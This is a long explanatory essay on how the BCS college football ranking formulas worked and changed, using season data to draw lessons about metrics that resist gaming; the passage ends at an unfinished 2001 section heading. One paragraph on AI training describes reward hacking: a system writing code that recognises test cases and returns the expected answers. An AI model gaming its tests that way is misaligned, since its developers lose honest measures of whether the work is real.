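# What college football's ranking formulas teach about designing metrics that resist gaming

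## Why college football needed a ranking formula, and what it means to game one

From 1998 to 2013, the Bowl Championship Series (BCS) used a formula to choose which two teams played for the national title in the top division of American college football. The formula combined polls, in which coaches, sportswriters or other voters ranked the teams, with computer rankings, which outside analysts calculated from game results. The top two teams on the resulting official list, the BCS standings, met in the title game. The organizers rewrote the formula several times, usually after a disputed season, and in 2014 a selection committee replaced it.

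That history is useful to anyone who scores people, organisations or machines with a number, because large sums depended on the standings, the teams knew roughly what the formula counted, and each fix was tested the following season.

### Why the results could not name a champion

College football teams represent universities and play about one game a week from the end of summer to early December. In most sports the results settle the title, because every team plays every other or the leading teams go on to a knockout playoff. In the top division of college football, neither happened. Callaghan, Mucha and Porter (2004), in *The Bowl Championship Series*, counted 117 teams playing 10 to 13 regular-season games each, so a team met at most about one in nine of its possible opponents. The professional National Football League then had 32 teams, each of which played 16 games against 13 different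 opponents, and it still held a 12-team playoff.

With 117 teams there are 6,786 possible pairings. The 2003 season counts in *Division I-A Postseason Football History and Status* (Sandbrook, 2004) imply that top-division teams played each other about 700 times, or roughly one game for every ten pairings. The small total matters less than the fact that most of these games were between members of the same conference, a league of (at that time) 8 to 14 universities. A game inside a conference gives one member a win and another a loss, so the conference's internal wins and losses are always equal, however good or bad its teams are. Only games between conferences can show which conference is stronger. In 2003 the six major conferences and Notre Dame, a famous team that belonged to none of them, played only 74 games against one another, including games played after the final standings came out.

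The season ended with bowl games instead of a playoff. These were single matches that cities had set up to attract winter tourists. Contracts tied conferences to specific bowls, which often kept the top two teams from playing each other. After the 1994 season, Nebraska ranked first in the polls and Penn State second, but Nebraska's conference had promised its champion to the Orange Bowl and Penn State's to the Rose Bowl. In testimony to the US Senate, Monts (2009) counted only nine bowl games between the top two teams from the end of the Second World War to the 1991 season. The title went to the team that finished first in the polls, and in 1997 the polls disagreed, so Michigan and Nebraska shared it.

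The obvious remedy was a playoff. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most American college sport, withdrew a plan for one in 1976. In 1988 its members voted 98 to 13 to stop work on the idea, citing, according to Sandbrook, interference with academic work, added pressure on coaches and players, and a lack of convincing evidence that a championship would do the sport much good. A third attempt ended in 1994. Someone still had to choose two teams when the results did not settle which two, and the conferences took on the job.

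### Who ran the BCS, and what a high rank was worth

The six major conferences and Notre Dame formed the BCS by agreement. The other five conferences of the top division later gained a larger role in it. A committee of 12 university presidents and chancellors managed its policy, format, contracts and division of revenue, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Perlman to chair BCS presidents' group*. The NCAA had no role in choosing the teams and did not count the BCS title as one of its championships.

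*Testimony of Harvey S. Perlman* (Perlman, 2009) explains the arrangement. Perlman, who was chancellor of the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and chaired the presidents' group, argued to the Senate that any title system needed the conferences' voluntary consent, since nobody could force them to take part. This is a fair description of the politics. It also means that the formula was owned by associations of the teams it ranked, a conflict of interest that few designers of metrics would choose.

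The BCS games were by far the richest bowls. In the 2003 season, four of them took in almost $148 million, against about $98 million for the other 24 bowls combined. *Conflicts of Interest Distort Public Evaluations* (Kotchen and Potoski, 2011) puts the net revenue that the BCS distributed at $126 million for the 2005 season and $182 million for 2010. An Associated Press report, CBS News' *College Football Conferences Net Record Take* (2011), gives about $170 million for 2010. The major conferences and Notre Dame, which had a little over half of the teams, received just over 87 percent of the money from 2005 through 2010.

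Less of this money depended on rank than the totals suggest, at least for the major conferences. Each of their champions was guaranteed a place in a BCS game, so each conference was guaranteed a payment, about $17 million in 2005 and $23 million in 2010. Rank decided who played for the title and which other teams the bowls could invite. A second team brought its conference another $4.5 million, rising to $6 million in 2010. The standings mattered much more to the five smaller conferences. From the 2006 season, their highest-ranked champion earned a place by finishing in the top 12, or in the top 16 and ahead of a major conference's champion. The five conferences shared 18 percent of net revenue if one of their teams qualified and 9 percent if none did. By Perlman's figures, the 18 percent share was about $19.3 million for the 2008 season, so having one team qualify brought them about $9.6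 million more.

Perlman offered these numbers in defence of the BCS and played down the money's effect on any one university. At Nebraska, BCS payments made up about 2 percent of a $75 million athletic budget, while each home game netted about $3 million. But Callaghan, Mucha and Porter add in *Random Walker Ranking for NCAA Division I-A Football* that appearing in a BCS game probably also brought in donations and student applications.

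Coaches had a financial stake in the rankings. According to Cambridge Blog (2010), Urban Meyer's contract with the University of Florida paid him $100,000 for reaching a major bowl and offered $450,000 in bonuses for a set of achievements that included finishing in the top ten of a national poll. Grant, Leadley and Zygmont, in *Just Win Baby?*, studied head coaches' pay from 2006 to 2010 and found that BCS ranking was one of seven variables that helped explain it. Good coaches tend to get both high rankings and high salaries, so this does not prove that universities paid for rank itself, though Florida did in Meyer's contract. Some of these coaches also voted in one of the polls used in the formula.

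### What the ranking was supposed to rank

People use rankings for different purposes, and a ranking that suits one may suit another poorly. *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (Feldman, 2026) distinguishes four of these purposes, drawing on Feldman's two decades of running a lacrosse rating site.

Prediction estimates how teams will perform in future games, and anyone can check it against the results. Retrospective evaluation judges what teams achieved in past games. Later results cannot refute it because it depends on a view of what counts as achievement, such as total wins or wins over strong opponents. Selection uses either kind of evidence to decide which teams enter a championship. Seeding arranges the chosen teams within the tournament, for example so that the two strongest do not meet in the first round. The NCAA's basketball committee applies different standards to these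 two decisions, leaning on wins and losses when it selects teams and preferring predictive ratings when it seeds them.

The BCS selected a field of only two teams, so seeding hardly mattered. Its stated aim was to match the "top two" teams. Callaghan and colleagues called that notion nebulous, since it could mean the two teams with the best whole season or the two playing best at the end of it.

The "most deserving" team may not be the "best", in the sense of most likely to win the next game. Two invented teams, Ashford and Brill, have each played 12 games against opponents of equal strength. Ashford won all 12, each by 4 points. Brill won 11 games by 22 points each and lost the other by 2. Ashford has the better record, and most people would call it the more deserving. But Brill outscored its opponents by an average of 20 points a game (11 × 22, minus 2, divided by 12) and Ashford by only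 4. A simple predictive model, which treats the difference between those averages as the expected margin, would favour Brill by 16 points. A cautious forecaster would predict a smaller margin but still pick Brill. The two standards therefore rank the teams in opposite orders, though neither ranking contains an arithmetic error.

Real schedules are unequal, which makes the comparison harder. If Ashford's opponents were weak and Brill's were strong, even the retrospective verdict is arguable. Callaghan and colleagues raise this question about an unbeaten team from a weak conference and a major-conference team with a loss or two, and they treat it as part of the basic difficulty of ranking college football teams. Coaches tend to use whichever standard suits them. When Alabama missed the four-team playoff in 2022, its coach, Nick Saban, objected that bookmakers would have favoured it against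 three of the four teams chosen. That may well have been true, but it was about prediction, and the decision also concerned what teams had earned.

The choice of standard also determines what a team gains by changing its behavior. If the ranking rewards large margins, Ashford has a reason to keep scoring after a game is safely won. If it rewards a record without losses, Brill has a reason to replace the opponent that beat it with an easier one.

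### Gaming, improvement and error

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what a metric's designer cares about. Nobody can observe a team's merit directly, so the BCS used votes, wins and calculations based on them. The *evaluated party* is the team, person or AI system whose conduct the metric scores. *Gaming* means raising one's score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. It need not involve cheating. For example, a coach breaks no rule of football by running up the score, which means adding points after the result is beyond doubt.

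One can write a team's score as the sum of three parts:

score = q + g + e

Here q is the quality the designer wants to measure, g is whatever the team adds through conduct that doesn't change q, and e is error that nobody controls. A team that recruits faster players or practises better raises q, and a good metric should reward that real improvement even if the team did it only to climb the standings. A team that pads its winning margins raises g. A snowstorm or a lucky bounce changes e.

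The last two parts can distort a single season's ranking by the same amount, but they call for different remedies. Random error tends to cancel out as games accumulate, so more data and better statistics reduce it. Some honest error is lopsided and doesn't cancel out (a formula may misjudge a whole conference because it played so few outsiders), but it stays much the same whether or not teams know about it. Error that the teams themselves cause grows when the prize grows or when they learn the formula, and another year of games may only give them more practice. To reduce this error, a designer has to change what teams gain from it.

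*Goodhart's law* describes what happens to a proxy under this pressure. Feldman quotes the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and credits it to the British economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. Goodhart did state the underlying idea that year, about monetary policy, but the sentence itself comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997. A proxy earns trust because it tracked quality while nobody was aiming at it. Once a reward depends on the proxy, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may have little to do with quality. Taken literally, the quoted sentence claims too much. Winning has always been a target in football, and wins remain decent evidence of a good team because it is hard to beat a given opponent without playing well. How badly a measure decays depends on how easily someone can raise g.

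It can be hard to tell gaming from improvement. Suppose a formula gives credit for strong opponents, and a university replaces a weak opponent with a strong one to get that credit. The team is no better, but voters learn more from the new game than they would have from the old one, and spectators probably prefer it. Feldman at one point asks that a ranking procedure have no influence at all on how teams behave, which is impossible for any ranking with a prize attached. Feldman also offers a more practical test, which is to find out what incentives a system creates and make sure they are consistent with fair competition.

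The same vocabulary applies to the training of AI systems. Developers train many of them by letting the system attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rule that assigns the score, called the *reward function*, is a proxy, and the AI system is the evaluated party. *Reward hacking* occurs when an AI system games the reward or test that scores it. For example, a developer who wants working software might reward a system whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the system might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Although a coach who runs up the score has usually thought about the standings first, reward hacking can arise without any such thought, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

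## How the BCS formula turned a season into a ranking

In 2003 the BCS formula gave every team a total by adding four numbers and subtracting a fifth. As in golf, the lowest total ranked first:

total = P + C + S/25 + L − Q

The National Football Foundation's *2003 Final Bowl Championship Series Standings* (2003), the official release, gives the rules for each term. P is the team's average rank in two polls, the Associated Press (AP) poll of sportswriters and the USA Today/ESPN poll of coaches. C is its average rank in seven computer rankings, leaving out the one that ranked it worst. L is the number of games it lost.

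S measures the schedule, and takes two steps to calculate. Each team first gets a strength-of-schedule figure:

strength of schedule = 2/3 × opponents' winning percentage + 1/3 × opponents' opponents' winning percentage

Suppose a team's opponents won 60 percent of their games, and the teams those opponents played won 51 percent of theirs. The formula gave the first number two-thirds of the weight and the second one-third, for a total of 0.40 + 0.17 = 0.57. It included the second number because the opponents may have won 60 percent of their games against weak teams. The formula then kept only the rank of the 0.57 among the 117 teams in the top division, which is S. Dividing S by 25 gave a penalty of 0.04 points for the hardest schedule and 4.68 for the easiest.

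Q is the quality-win bonus, the extra credit for beating a highly ranked team. A win over the top team was worth 1.0, a win over the second team 0.9, and so on down to 0.1 for the tenth. Because the bonus would otherwise affect the standings used to calculate it, the organizers ranked the opponents on the first four terms alone. A team that beat the same opponent twice got the bonus only once.

Adding the terms together determines how much each one counts relative to the others. A loss carried a one-point penalty, the same as dropping one place in both polls or 25 places in schedule strength, and a win over the top team cancelled it exactly. These equivalences have no obvious statistical basis. They also understate the full effect of losing, because a loss also affects a team's poll and computer rankings.

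### The 2003 season in full

Oklahoma entered the last weekend of the 2003 season unbeaten and ranked first in both polls and all seven computer rankings. It then lost its conference championship game to Kansas State, 35–7, which left three major-conference teams with one loss each: Oklahoma, Louisiana State University (LSU) and the University of Southern California (USC). Their final totals were as follows.

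| Team | Polls | Computers | Schedule | Losses | Bonus | Total | Polls + computers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 3 | 1.17 | 11/25 = 0.44 | 1 | −0.5 | 5.11 | 4.17 |
| LSU | 2 | 1.83 | 29/25 = 1.16 | 1 | 0 | 5.99 | 3.83 |
| USC | 1 | 2.67 | 37/25 = 1.48 | 1 | 0 | 6.15 | 3.67 |

In Oklahoma's computer average, C, five rankings placed the team first, one placed it second and the New York Times ranking placed it fifth. The formula dropped the fifth place and averaged the rest: (5 × 1 + 2) / 6 = 1.17. Oklahoma also earned a bonus of 0.5 for beating sixth-ranked Texas, while LSU earned no bonus.

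USC, first in both polls, missed the title game by 0.16 points. LSU beat Oklahoma in that game to win the BCS title, while USC won the Rose Bowl and AP voters named it champion. In *The BCS Era*, Palm calls this the split title the BCS was created to avoid.

Oklahoma stayed first after a 28-point defeat because it had started with a large lead. A week earlier, University of Oklahoma Athletics (2003) gave its total as 2.06, nearly five points better than USC's. The defeat added 3.05 points to Oklahoma's total. Two of those came from the polls, where Oklahoma fell from first to third, and one came from the loss term. The computer average added only 0.17, partly because the computer rankings could no longer count the margin. The schedule term fell by 0.12 because playing Kansas State made Oklahoma's schedule harder.

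That weekend showed that a team could lose its bonus for beating a strong opponent by beating that opponent again. LSU went in with a 0.4 bonus for an earlier win over Georgia, then ranked seventh. It beat Georgia again, 34–13, for the conference championship. Georgia fell to 12th, outside the range that earned credit, and LSU's bonus disappeared. LSU was still much better off winning, since a second loss would have worsened its score by a full point even before any voter reacted.

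The other detail is that the pairing depended on a game none of the three teams played in. USC had beaten Hawaii in September, so Hawaii's record counted towards USC's schedule. Hawaii's game against Boise State finished at about 3 a.m. Eastern time on the Sunday the BCS announced the pairings. Palm calculated that the game was worth 0.2 points to USC, according to University of Oklahoma Athletics' *Sooners To Battle LSU in Sugar Bowl* (2003). That equals five places in the schedule ranking, and USC trailed LSU by the equivalent of only four. Hawaii lost, but if it had won, USC would have gone to the title game instead of LSU.

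Any measure of schedule strength has to respond to what opponents do in their other games, and USC's win over Hawaii would have been slightly more impressive if Hawaii had been a better team. But the formula's response could be out of proportion to the change. Many teams in the middle of the list had schedules of almost the same strength, so one result could move a team past several of them, and the formula applied the same 0.04 penalty for every place, however small the underlying difference.

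### A computer ranking that already contains the schedule

Whether the formula needed a schedule term depends partly on what the computer rankings contained. Most of their creators kept at least some details private. The exception was the Colley Matrix, which *Colley's Bias Free College Football Ranking Method* defines completely. The matrix uses only wins and losses between top-division teams, not scores, dates or locations.

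Colley starts with a slightly altered winning percentage. For a team with w wins in n games, the rating r is

r = (1 + w) / (2 + n)

A team that hasn't played is rated 1/2. One win raises it to 2/3 and one loss lowers it to 1/3, whereas a plain winning percentage would be 100 or 0 after a single game. The formula adds 1 to a team's wins and 2 to its games before dividing, a method that comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It gives the best estimate of an unknown quantity between 0 and 1 when every value is equally likely beforehand.

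This rating takes no account of opponents. To bring them in, Colley rewrites the number of wins. If l is the number of losses, then

w = (w − l)/2 + n/2

The n/2 at the end is the same as adding 1/2, the rating of an average team, for each opponent, so the simple formula in effect treats every opponent as average. Colley replaces each 1/2 with that opponent's actual rating, so a team with strong opponents gets credit for more wins than it had, and a team with weak ones gets credit for fewer.

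Each team's rating now depends on its opponents' ratings, which depend on their opponents' ratings, and so on. One can solve this by starting everyone off with the simple rating and recalculating until the numbers settle. One can also solve it in a single step, because putting the corrected wins into the rating formula gives one linear equation for each team:

(2 + n) × r − (sum of opponents' ratings) = 1 + (w − l)/2

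For 117 teams, that makes 117 equations with 117 unknowns. The Colley Matrix is the grid of numbers on the left-hand side. In each team's row, the entry in its own column is 2 + n, where n is the number of games the team played. The entry in every other team's column is the negative of the number of times the two teams met.

Three teams are enough to see it work. Suppose A has beaten B once and B has beaten C twice, while A and C have not met. The equations are

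3a − b = 3/2

−a + 5b − 2c = 3/2

−2b + 4c = 0

and the solution is a = 15/22, b = 12/22 and c = 6/22, or about 0.68, 0.55 and 0.27. Without the schedule correction the ratings would have been 0.67, 0.60 and 0.25. B loses the most, because two of its three games were against a team that never won. A gains a little for beating a team with a winning record, and C gains a little because both its losses were to that same team. The three ratings still average 1/2, as they always do under this method, so no team can rise unless others fall.

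The method also ignores whom a team beat, because the right-hand side of each equation includes its wins and losses but not which opponents they came against. The ratings depend only on every team's record and list of opponents. If those stay the same, a team with one loss gets the same rating whether it lost to its best opponent or its worst, which many fans would object to.

Park and Newman, in *A network-based ranking system for US college football*, account for the schedule differently, by using who beat whom. If A beats B and B beats C, A gets a fraction of a win over C, and a smaller fraction for each further step along the chain. Beating a team that has won many games therefore brings many indirect wins. The totals for the 2004 season agreed well with the official computer rankings, with a correlation of 0.90 across the top 25 teams.

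In 2003 the Colley Matrix ranked Oklahoma first, LSU second and USC third, the same order as the final BCS standings. Colley's method produced this order without a separate schedule term or any bonus.

### Double counting, and when it is justified

*Double counting* means giving a factor separate weight when other terms of the formula already include it. Callaghan and colleagues concluded that this was the real flaw in the BCS formula and that people had wrongly blamed the computer rankings. In their view, the polls and computer rankings already reflected schedules and good wins, so adding S and subtracting Q gave those factors more weight than the voters and programmers had thought they deserved.

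The last column of the table shows the effect of the extra terms. With polls and computer rankings alone, USC comes first on 3.67, LSU second on 3.83 and Oklahoma third on 4.17, the reverse of the official order. (Callaghan and colleagues give LSU 3.93 because they print its computer average as 1.93 instead of the official 1.83, but the order is the same.) Schedule and bonus together favoured Oklahoma over USC by 1.54 points, turning a deficit of 0.50 into a lead of 1.04. LSU overtook USC on the schedule term alone, because its schedule ranked eight places higher. The loss term also repeated something every voter and every computer program had already considered, but it made no difference among these three teams.

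The formula could count one win several times. Beating Texas improved Oklahoma's standing in the computer rankings and presumably in the polls. Texas's good record also strengthened Oklahoma's schedule figure, and the win earned Oklahoma the bonus.

Still, a sum isn't wrong merely because a factor appears in it more than once. What matters is the total weight the factor ends up with. Suppose the polls measure a team's results plus some weight a on the difficulty of its schedule, and the computer rankings measure results plus a weight b on the same thing. If the designer believes that the correct weight is d, the two together should carry 2d, and a separate schedule term should have the weight

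k = 2d − a − b

If both inputs account for schedule strength correctly, k is zero, and Callaghan and colleagues are right that the schedule term only does harm. If the computer rankings account for it correctly but the voters ignore it, k equals d, and leaving the term out would be a mistake. The case for the term therefore depends largely on how the voters behave.

*Econometric tests of American college football's conventional wisdom* (Logan, 2010) tested coaches' and fans' beliefs about poll voters against 25 years of AP polls and found that voters paid no attention to the strength of a defeated opponent. Ohio State University's summary of the study, *Think College Football Teams Punished For Late Losses?*, says that voters consider little besides winning and losing. If so, half of the premise behind the double-counting diagnosis is false.

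Callaghan and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the 2003 standings. Six teams finished the regular season with one loss. Three were the major-conference teams in the table, and the other three, Miami University of Ohio, Boise State and Texas Christian, came from smaller conferences. If the polls and computer rankings had depended only on records, all six would have been near the top. But the smaller-conference teams had average poll rankings of 14.5, 17 and 19, so something other than their records was lowering their rankings.

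But the cause may have been where they started in the polls rather than their schedules. Critics have long accused poll voters of favouring the traditional powers and of barely reordering teams that keep winning. If they are right, a team from an unfashionable conference that starts the season low will stay low, even if no voter looks at its opponents. Palm thinks something similar hurt Auburn in 2004, when USC and Oklahoma started the season first and second in the polls, won every game and never moved. Auburn also won every game but finished third, though Palm adds that its poor non-conference schedule hurt it too.

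If voters overlook weak schedules and the computer rankings don't, teams with weak schedules should do better in the polls than in the computer rankings. In the official 2003 table, this holds for the top three teams. USC had the easiest schedule of the three and did better with the voters, while Oklahoma had the hardest and did better in the computer rankings. It fails for the five top-25 teams from smaller conferences. Voters ranked four of them lower than the computer rankings did (Miami of Ohio by more than eight places) and ranked Boise State almost the same. Yet Texas Christian and Boise State had weak schedules, which added 3.80 and 4.20 points to their totals.

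One season isn't enough to prove it, but the pattern suggests no single value of k would have worked. A schedule term may have corrected the voters' view of USC, but it also penalized most of the smaller-conference teams, which voters already ranked lower than the computers did. If the polls were at fault, the designers would have done better to correct them or give them less weight than to add a schedule term to every team's total.

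The correct weight d is also hard to establish. Park and Newman's method has one adjustable number, which sets the value of an indirect win relative to a direct one. They tested a range of values by counting how often the higher-ranked team had won its games that season, and got about 80 percent across most of the range. Game results alone therefore don't determine very precisely how much an opponent's strength should count, so someone has to choose the weight.

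Even a designer who wanted a separate term could have found a better one than S. It counted only the records of a team's opponents and their opponents, while the Colley Matrix follows the whole chain. S also relied on raw winning percentages, which are a poor measure of a conference's strength because its members mostly play each other.

One justification for an explicit schedule-strength term doesn't depend on accuracy. The organizers might have wanted teams to arrange harder games, and the term lets athletic directors see how much such a game is worth. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the term's weight an incentive, which should be judged by whether schedules improve.

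### The formula used from 2004

For the 2004 season the organizers removed the schedule, loss and bonus terms. Three components remained, each worth one third:

BCS average = (AP share + coaches' share + computer share) / 3

The team with the highest average now ranked first. Each poll ballot gave 25 points to the top team, 24 to the next and so on down to 1. A team's share of a poll was its points divided by the most it could have received. In the computer component, teams earned points on the same scale from each of the six remaining rankings (the New York Times had withdrawn). The formula dropped each team's highest and lowest scores, added the other four and divided by 100.

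USC ranked first in the National Football Foundation's *2004 Final Bowl Championship Series Standings* (2004) with a score of 0.977, the average of its shares of the possible points in two polls and a set of computer rankings. It had 1,599 of 1,625 points in the AP poll (0.984) and 1,490 of 1,525 in the coaches' poll (0.977). The six computer rankings gave it 24, 24, 25, 25, 24 and 24 points. Dropping the highest and lowest left 97 of a possible 100 (0.970).

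With only two kinds of input left, the balance between them mattered more. Polls and computer rankings had counted equally in the sum P + C, but now the polls had two thirds of the weight. According to the same release, each computer ranking accounts for schedule strength, but there is no such statement about the polls. The revision ended the double counting, but if Logan is right about voters, it also left schedules with less weight than either group of experts might have wanted.

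Under the new rules, LSU and USC would have played for the 2003 title. The first-place votes listed in USC Athletics' *We're No. 1!!* (2003) imply 63 voting coaches and a maximum of 1,575 points. UPI (2003) reported 1,542 points for USC, 1,516 for LSU and 1,449 for Oklahoma, so the coaches' shares were 0.979, 0.963 and 0.920. *Updated 2003 BCS Standings* (Crayton, 2009) lists AP poll shares of 0.982, 0.972 and 0.918. The six surviving computer rankings give USC 0.92, LSU 0.96 and Oklahoma 1.00. Averaging the two polls and the computer score gives LSU 0.965, USC 0.960 and Oklahoma 0.946.

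TigerNet's *BCS Announces Changes to Formula* reports that the organizers got the same pairing when they applied the formula to past seasons. The formula would also have sent Oregon to the 2001 title game instead of Nebraska. The organizers presented these results as a sign that the formula was fair and accurate, but they chose it already knowing which pairings had caused trouble, so it would be expected to correct them.

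The AP poll withdrew after the 2004 season and a Harris Interactive poll replaced it, but the formula kept its three equal parts and its rule for dropping scores, according to The Spokesman-Review's *BCS standings*.

### What vote shares and trimming change

A rank records the order of the teams but not the distance between them. In the 2003 coaches' poll, LSU was 26 points behind USC, and Oklahoma was 67 points behind LSU. In the AP poll, the same gaps were about 15 and 89 points. The old formula counted each of these four gaps as one place. Kevin Weiberg, the BCS coordinator when the formula changed, said the reason for the change was that a team could lead a poll by one point or by 200 and the average rank would look the same.

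Ranks can also make the gap between two teams depend on a third. In the final AP poll of 2004, California was fourth with 1,399 points, Utah was fifth with 1,345, and Texas was sixth with 1,337. If Utah had received nine fewer points, California would have been one place ahead of Texas instead of two, even though no voter had changed their mind about either team. California's lead over Texas in vote share would have stayed at 0.038.

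Using vote shares instead of poll ranks gave every ballot a small effect on the result. Under the old rules, one ballot usually changed nothing, but in a very close poll it could move a team a whole place. That was worth half a point in the total, which would have been three times the gap between LSU and USC in 2003. California and Texas finished five points apart in the 2004 coaches' poll, which was a full place by rank but only 0.003 in vote share.

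The organizers made this change only for the polls. The computer component still used ranks, so two teams with almost equal ratings in a computer program still ended up a full point apart. This is why LSU finishes ahead of USC in the rerun of 2003. USC's leads in the two polls shrink to 0.009 and 0.017 when measured in votes, while LSU's lead of one place in nearly every computer ranking is still worth 0.04. Measuring one input more finely shifts influence towards the inputs that are still measured coarsely.

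Trimming drops the extreme values before averaging, so a single eccentric ranking can't distort the result. In 2004, five of the six rankings gave Arizona State between 13 and 16 points, and the Billingsley ranking gave it none. Trimming gave the team a computer share of 0.56 instead of the 0.48 a plain average would have produced. Conversely, only Billingsley had Pittsburgh and Florida in the top 25, so trimming removed their only points and left them with a computer share of zero.

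The 2003 formula had dropped only a team's worst computer ranking, which helped most when a team's computer rankings varied most. Oklahoma's average would have been 1.71 instead of 1.17 if the New York Times ranking had counted. The rule also explains USC's narrow lead over LSU in the sum of the poll and computer averages. With all seven computer rankings included, the two teams tie at 3.86. They also tie, at 4.00, if the best ranking is dropped along with the worst. Oklahoma is third each time, so the argument that USC belonged in the title game still holds, but the claim that it belonged in first place depends on dropping only the worst ranking.

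Trimming also has a drawback, because the outlier may be right. In 2003, the New York Times gave all five smaller-conference teams in the top 25 their worst ranking, often by a wide margin. It ranked Miami of Ohio 22nd, while the other six rankings placed the team between third and tenth. The Times ranking may have been unfair to small conferences, or it may have accounted for something about their opponents that the others missed. The rule discarded it without anyone having to find out which. Trimming also doesn't help when several rankings share an error, because it removes only one score from each end, so a second mistaken score still counts.

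The BCS formula dropped the most extreme scores from the computer rankings, whose analysts, according to Callaghan and colleagues, worked without pay. But it counted every coach's ballot in full, including those of coaches whose own teams were in the race. A coach who left a rival off the ballot instead of ranking it second took 24 points from it. With 61 coaches voting, as in 2004, that lowered the rival's BCS average by about 0.005, slightly more than the gap between LSU and USC in the rerun of 2003.

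## Margin of victory: why it was counted, weakened and removed

From 2002, the computer rankings in the BCS formula could consider who won each game but not the score. Until then, many of them had used the margin of victory, which is the winner's points minus the loser's. The organizers reduced its influence after the 2000 season and banned it after the 2001 season, each time following a dispute about who should play for the title. The ban deprived the rankings of information about the teams, and it is doubtful how much it improved the teams' behaviour.

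### What the score adds to the result

A ranking that uses only wins and losses counts a 3-point win the same as a 40-point win. Feldman considers this a virtue in sports with many games and a drawback in sports with few. College football has few games, and its margins are large, averaging about 19 points in the top division in the 2025–26 season.

A simple model shows how much the result leaves out. Suppose one team is d points better than another, meaning that it would win by d on average, and that luck shifts the actual margin by about 16 points in a typical game (the standard deviation of a bell curve). An analyst who wants to estimate d learns less from the result than from the score. The share of the information that survives is

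share = φ(x)² / (p × (1 − p))

where x is d/16, p is the better team's chance of winning, and φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. For two even teams the share is 64 percent, so 100 results give as precise an estimate as 64 scores. A team that is 20 points better wins about 89 percent of the time, and the share drops to 35 percent. For a team 32 points better it is 13 percent, and a whole 12-game record is then worth no more than the scores of one or two games. Title contenders play many lopsided games, so their records reveal least about the very teams the BCS had to separate.

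The statistician Andrew Karl, who built a ranking under the BCS rules, said in Scientific American's *Statistician Creates Alternate Model for College Football Rankings* that the restriction to wins and losses was the system's biggest weakness. Unbeaten teams are the extreme case, because many models that use only results give them infinite odds of winning. Raising an unbeaten team's rating always makes its wins look more likely, and it has no losses to pull the rating back down. Analysts avoid this by adding an assumption. Colley's formula adds one win and two games to every team's record, and Karl assumes that extreme team strengths are unlikely.

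Scores can mislead too. The model above assumes both teams try equally hard until the end, but a coach who leads by 30 may send in the reserves or keep the best players on the field. The last few scores then depend more on that choice than on the team's strength. Feldman quotes a remark about baseball that a 15-run win isn't five times as informative as a 3-run win. Even Colley, whose method ignores scores, calls them "a good start" on the website Colley Rankings and mentions mathematical functions that compress lopsided scores.

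### How much better margins predict

Barrow, Drayer and colleagues (2013) made the broadest comparison in *Ranking rankings*. They tested eight ranking methods, each in two versions, one using wins and losses and the other using score differences. Their data covered 56 seasons of top-division college football, 22 of college basketball, 32 of professional basketball and 112 of professional baseball. For each season, they divided the games into 20 groups, hid one group at a time, ranked the teams on the rest and predicted the results of the hidden games.

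In both college sports, the versions that used scores usually predicted better. In football, least squares and the random walker method also beat the others by a statistically significant amount. Least squares chooses the ratings whose differences come closest to the actual margins. The random walker method follows imaginary voters who keep switching their allegiance, usually to the winner of a game. In its summary of results, *Ranking rankings* reports the advantage of scores only for the college sports. That fits Feldman's point about scarce games, since a professional baseball team plays 162 in a regular season, which gives its win-loss record time to reflect how good the team is.

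Karl returned to the question with Jennifer Broatch in *Multivariate Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Joint Estimation of Sporting Outcomes* (Broatch and Karl, 2017), using the nine football seasons from 2005 to 2013. They began with a model that estimated each team's tendency to win from wins and losses alone. They then added ratings for offence and defence, estimated from the scores, and let these influence the estimated tendency to win. Both models gave a probability for each hidden game, and they measured how wrong it was with a penalty called log-loss. For example, a forecast that a team has a 70 percent chance of winning has a log-loss of 0.36 if the team wins and 1.20 if it loses.

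The model with scores forecast a significant majority of games better in each of the nine seasons. Yards gained per play also improved the forecasts, but less than scores did, and sacks (tackles of the quarterback before he can throw) helped even less. Fumbles, which involve more luck, generally didn't help. In college basketball, adding scores improved the average forecast in 17 of 19 national tournaments.

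The football test counted how many forecasts improved but not by how much, so the gain it shows is dependable but may be modest. This kind of test is also not quite the same as forecasting, because a hidden game can come earlier in the season than the games used to predict it. Still, two studies with different methods found that margins improve predictions, and one of the BCS's own analysts agreed. Jeff Sagarin, who produced rankings for USA Today, published one rating with margins and another without them for the BCS. *Why Jeff Sagarin Doesn't Deserve to Have a Hand in the BCS* (Luther, 2018) quotes him describing the BCS version as "politically correct" but "less accurate in its predictions for upcoming games".

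Sagarin's two lists could differ widely. In one week of the 2009 season, USC ranked first with margins and fourth without them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *These rankings would be considered rank in Westwood* (2009). Before the title game of January 2013, the margin-based rating favoured Alabama over Notre Dame by 3 points, while the margin-free BCS version favoured Notre Dame by almost as much. Alabama won 42–14. One game is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the larger studies.

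Counting margins improved forecasts, which was a good reason to use them if the BCS wanted the best teams rather than the most deserving. The organizers never clearly chose between those two goals.

### Florida State and Miami in 2000

The BCS formula used eight computer rankings in 2000. Officials had no policy on how much margin of victory should count, so the analyst behind each ranking picked a weight, and nobody chose the total weight that margins had in the formula. According to Sports Illustrated's *Compute This*, only the Seattle Times ranking ignored margins. The Dunkel Index relied on them heavily.

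Oklahoma finished the 2000 season as the only unbeaten team. Miami, with one loss, was second in both polls. Florida State's only loss was to Miami, 27–24, in October. But five of the eight computer rankings put Florida State first, and the team took second place in the standings by 0.32 points.

Miami's case for ranking above Florida State was that it had beaten Florida State and both teams had one loss. The same reasoning would have put Washington above Miami, since Washington also finished with one loss and had beaten Miami 34–29. Yet both polls and the BCS standings ranked Washington below Miami.

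Margins could easily have decided the race. The formula at that time dropped a team's worst computer ranking and averaged the other seven, so one place in one ranking was worth about 0.14 points. A total change of three places across those seven rankings would have put Miami second. Outsiders couldn't tell whether margins made that much difference, because they couldn't rerun the private formulas without them. Miami's coach, Butch Davis, said, "I'd like to know exactly what's being fed into the computers."

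### Oregon and Nebraska in 2001

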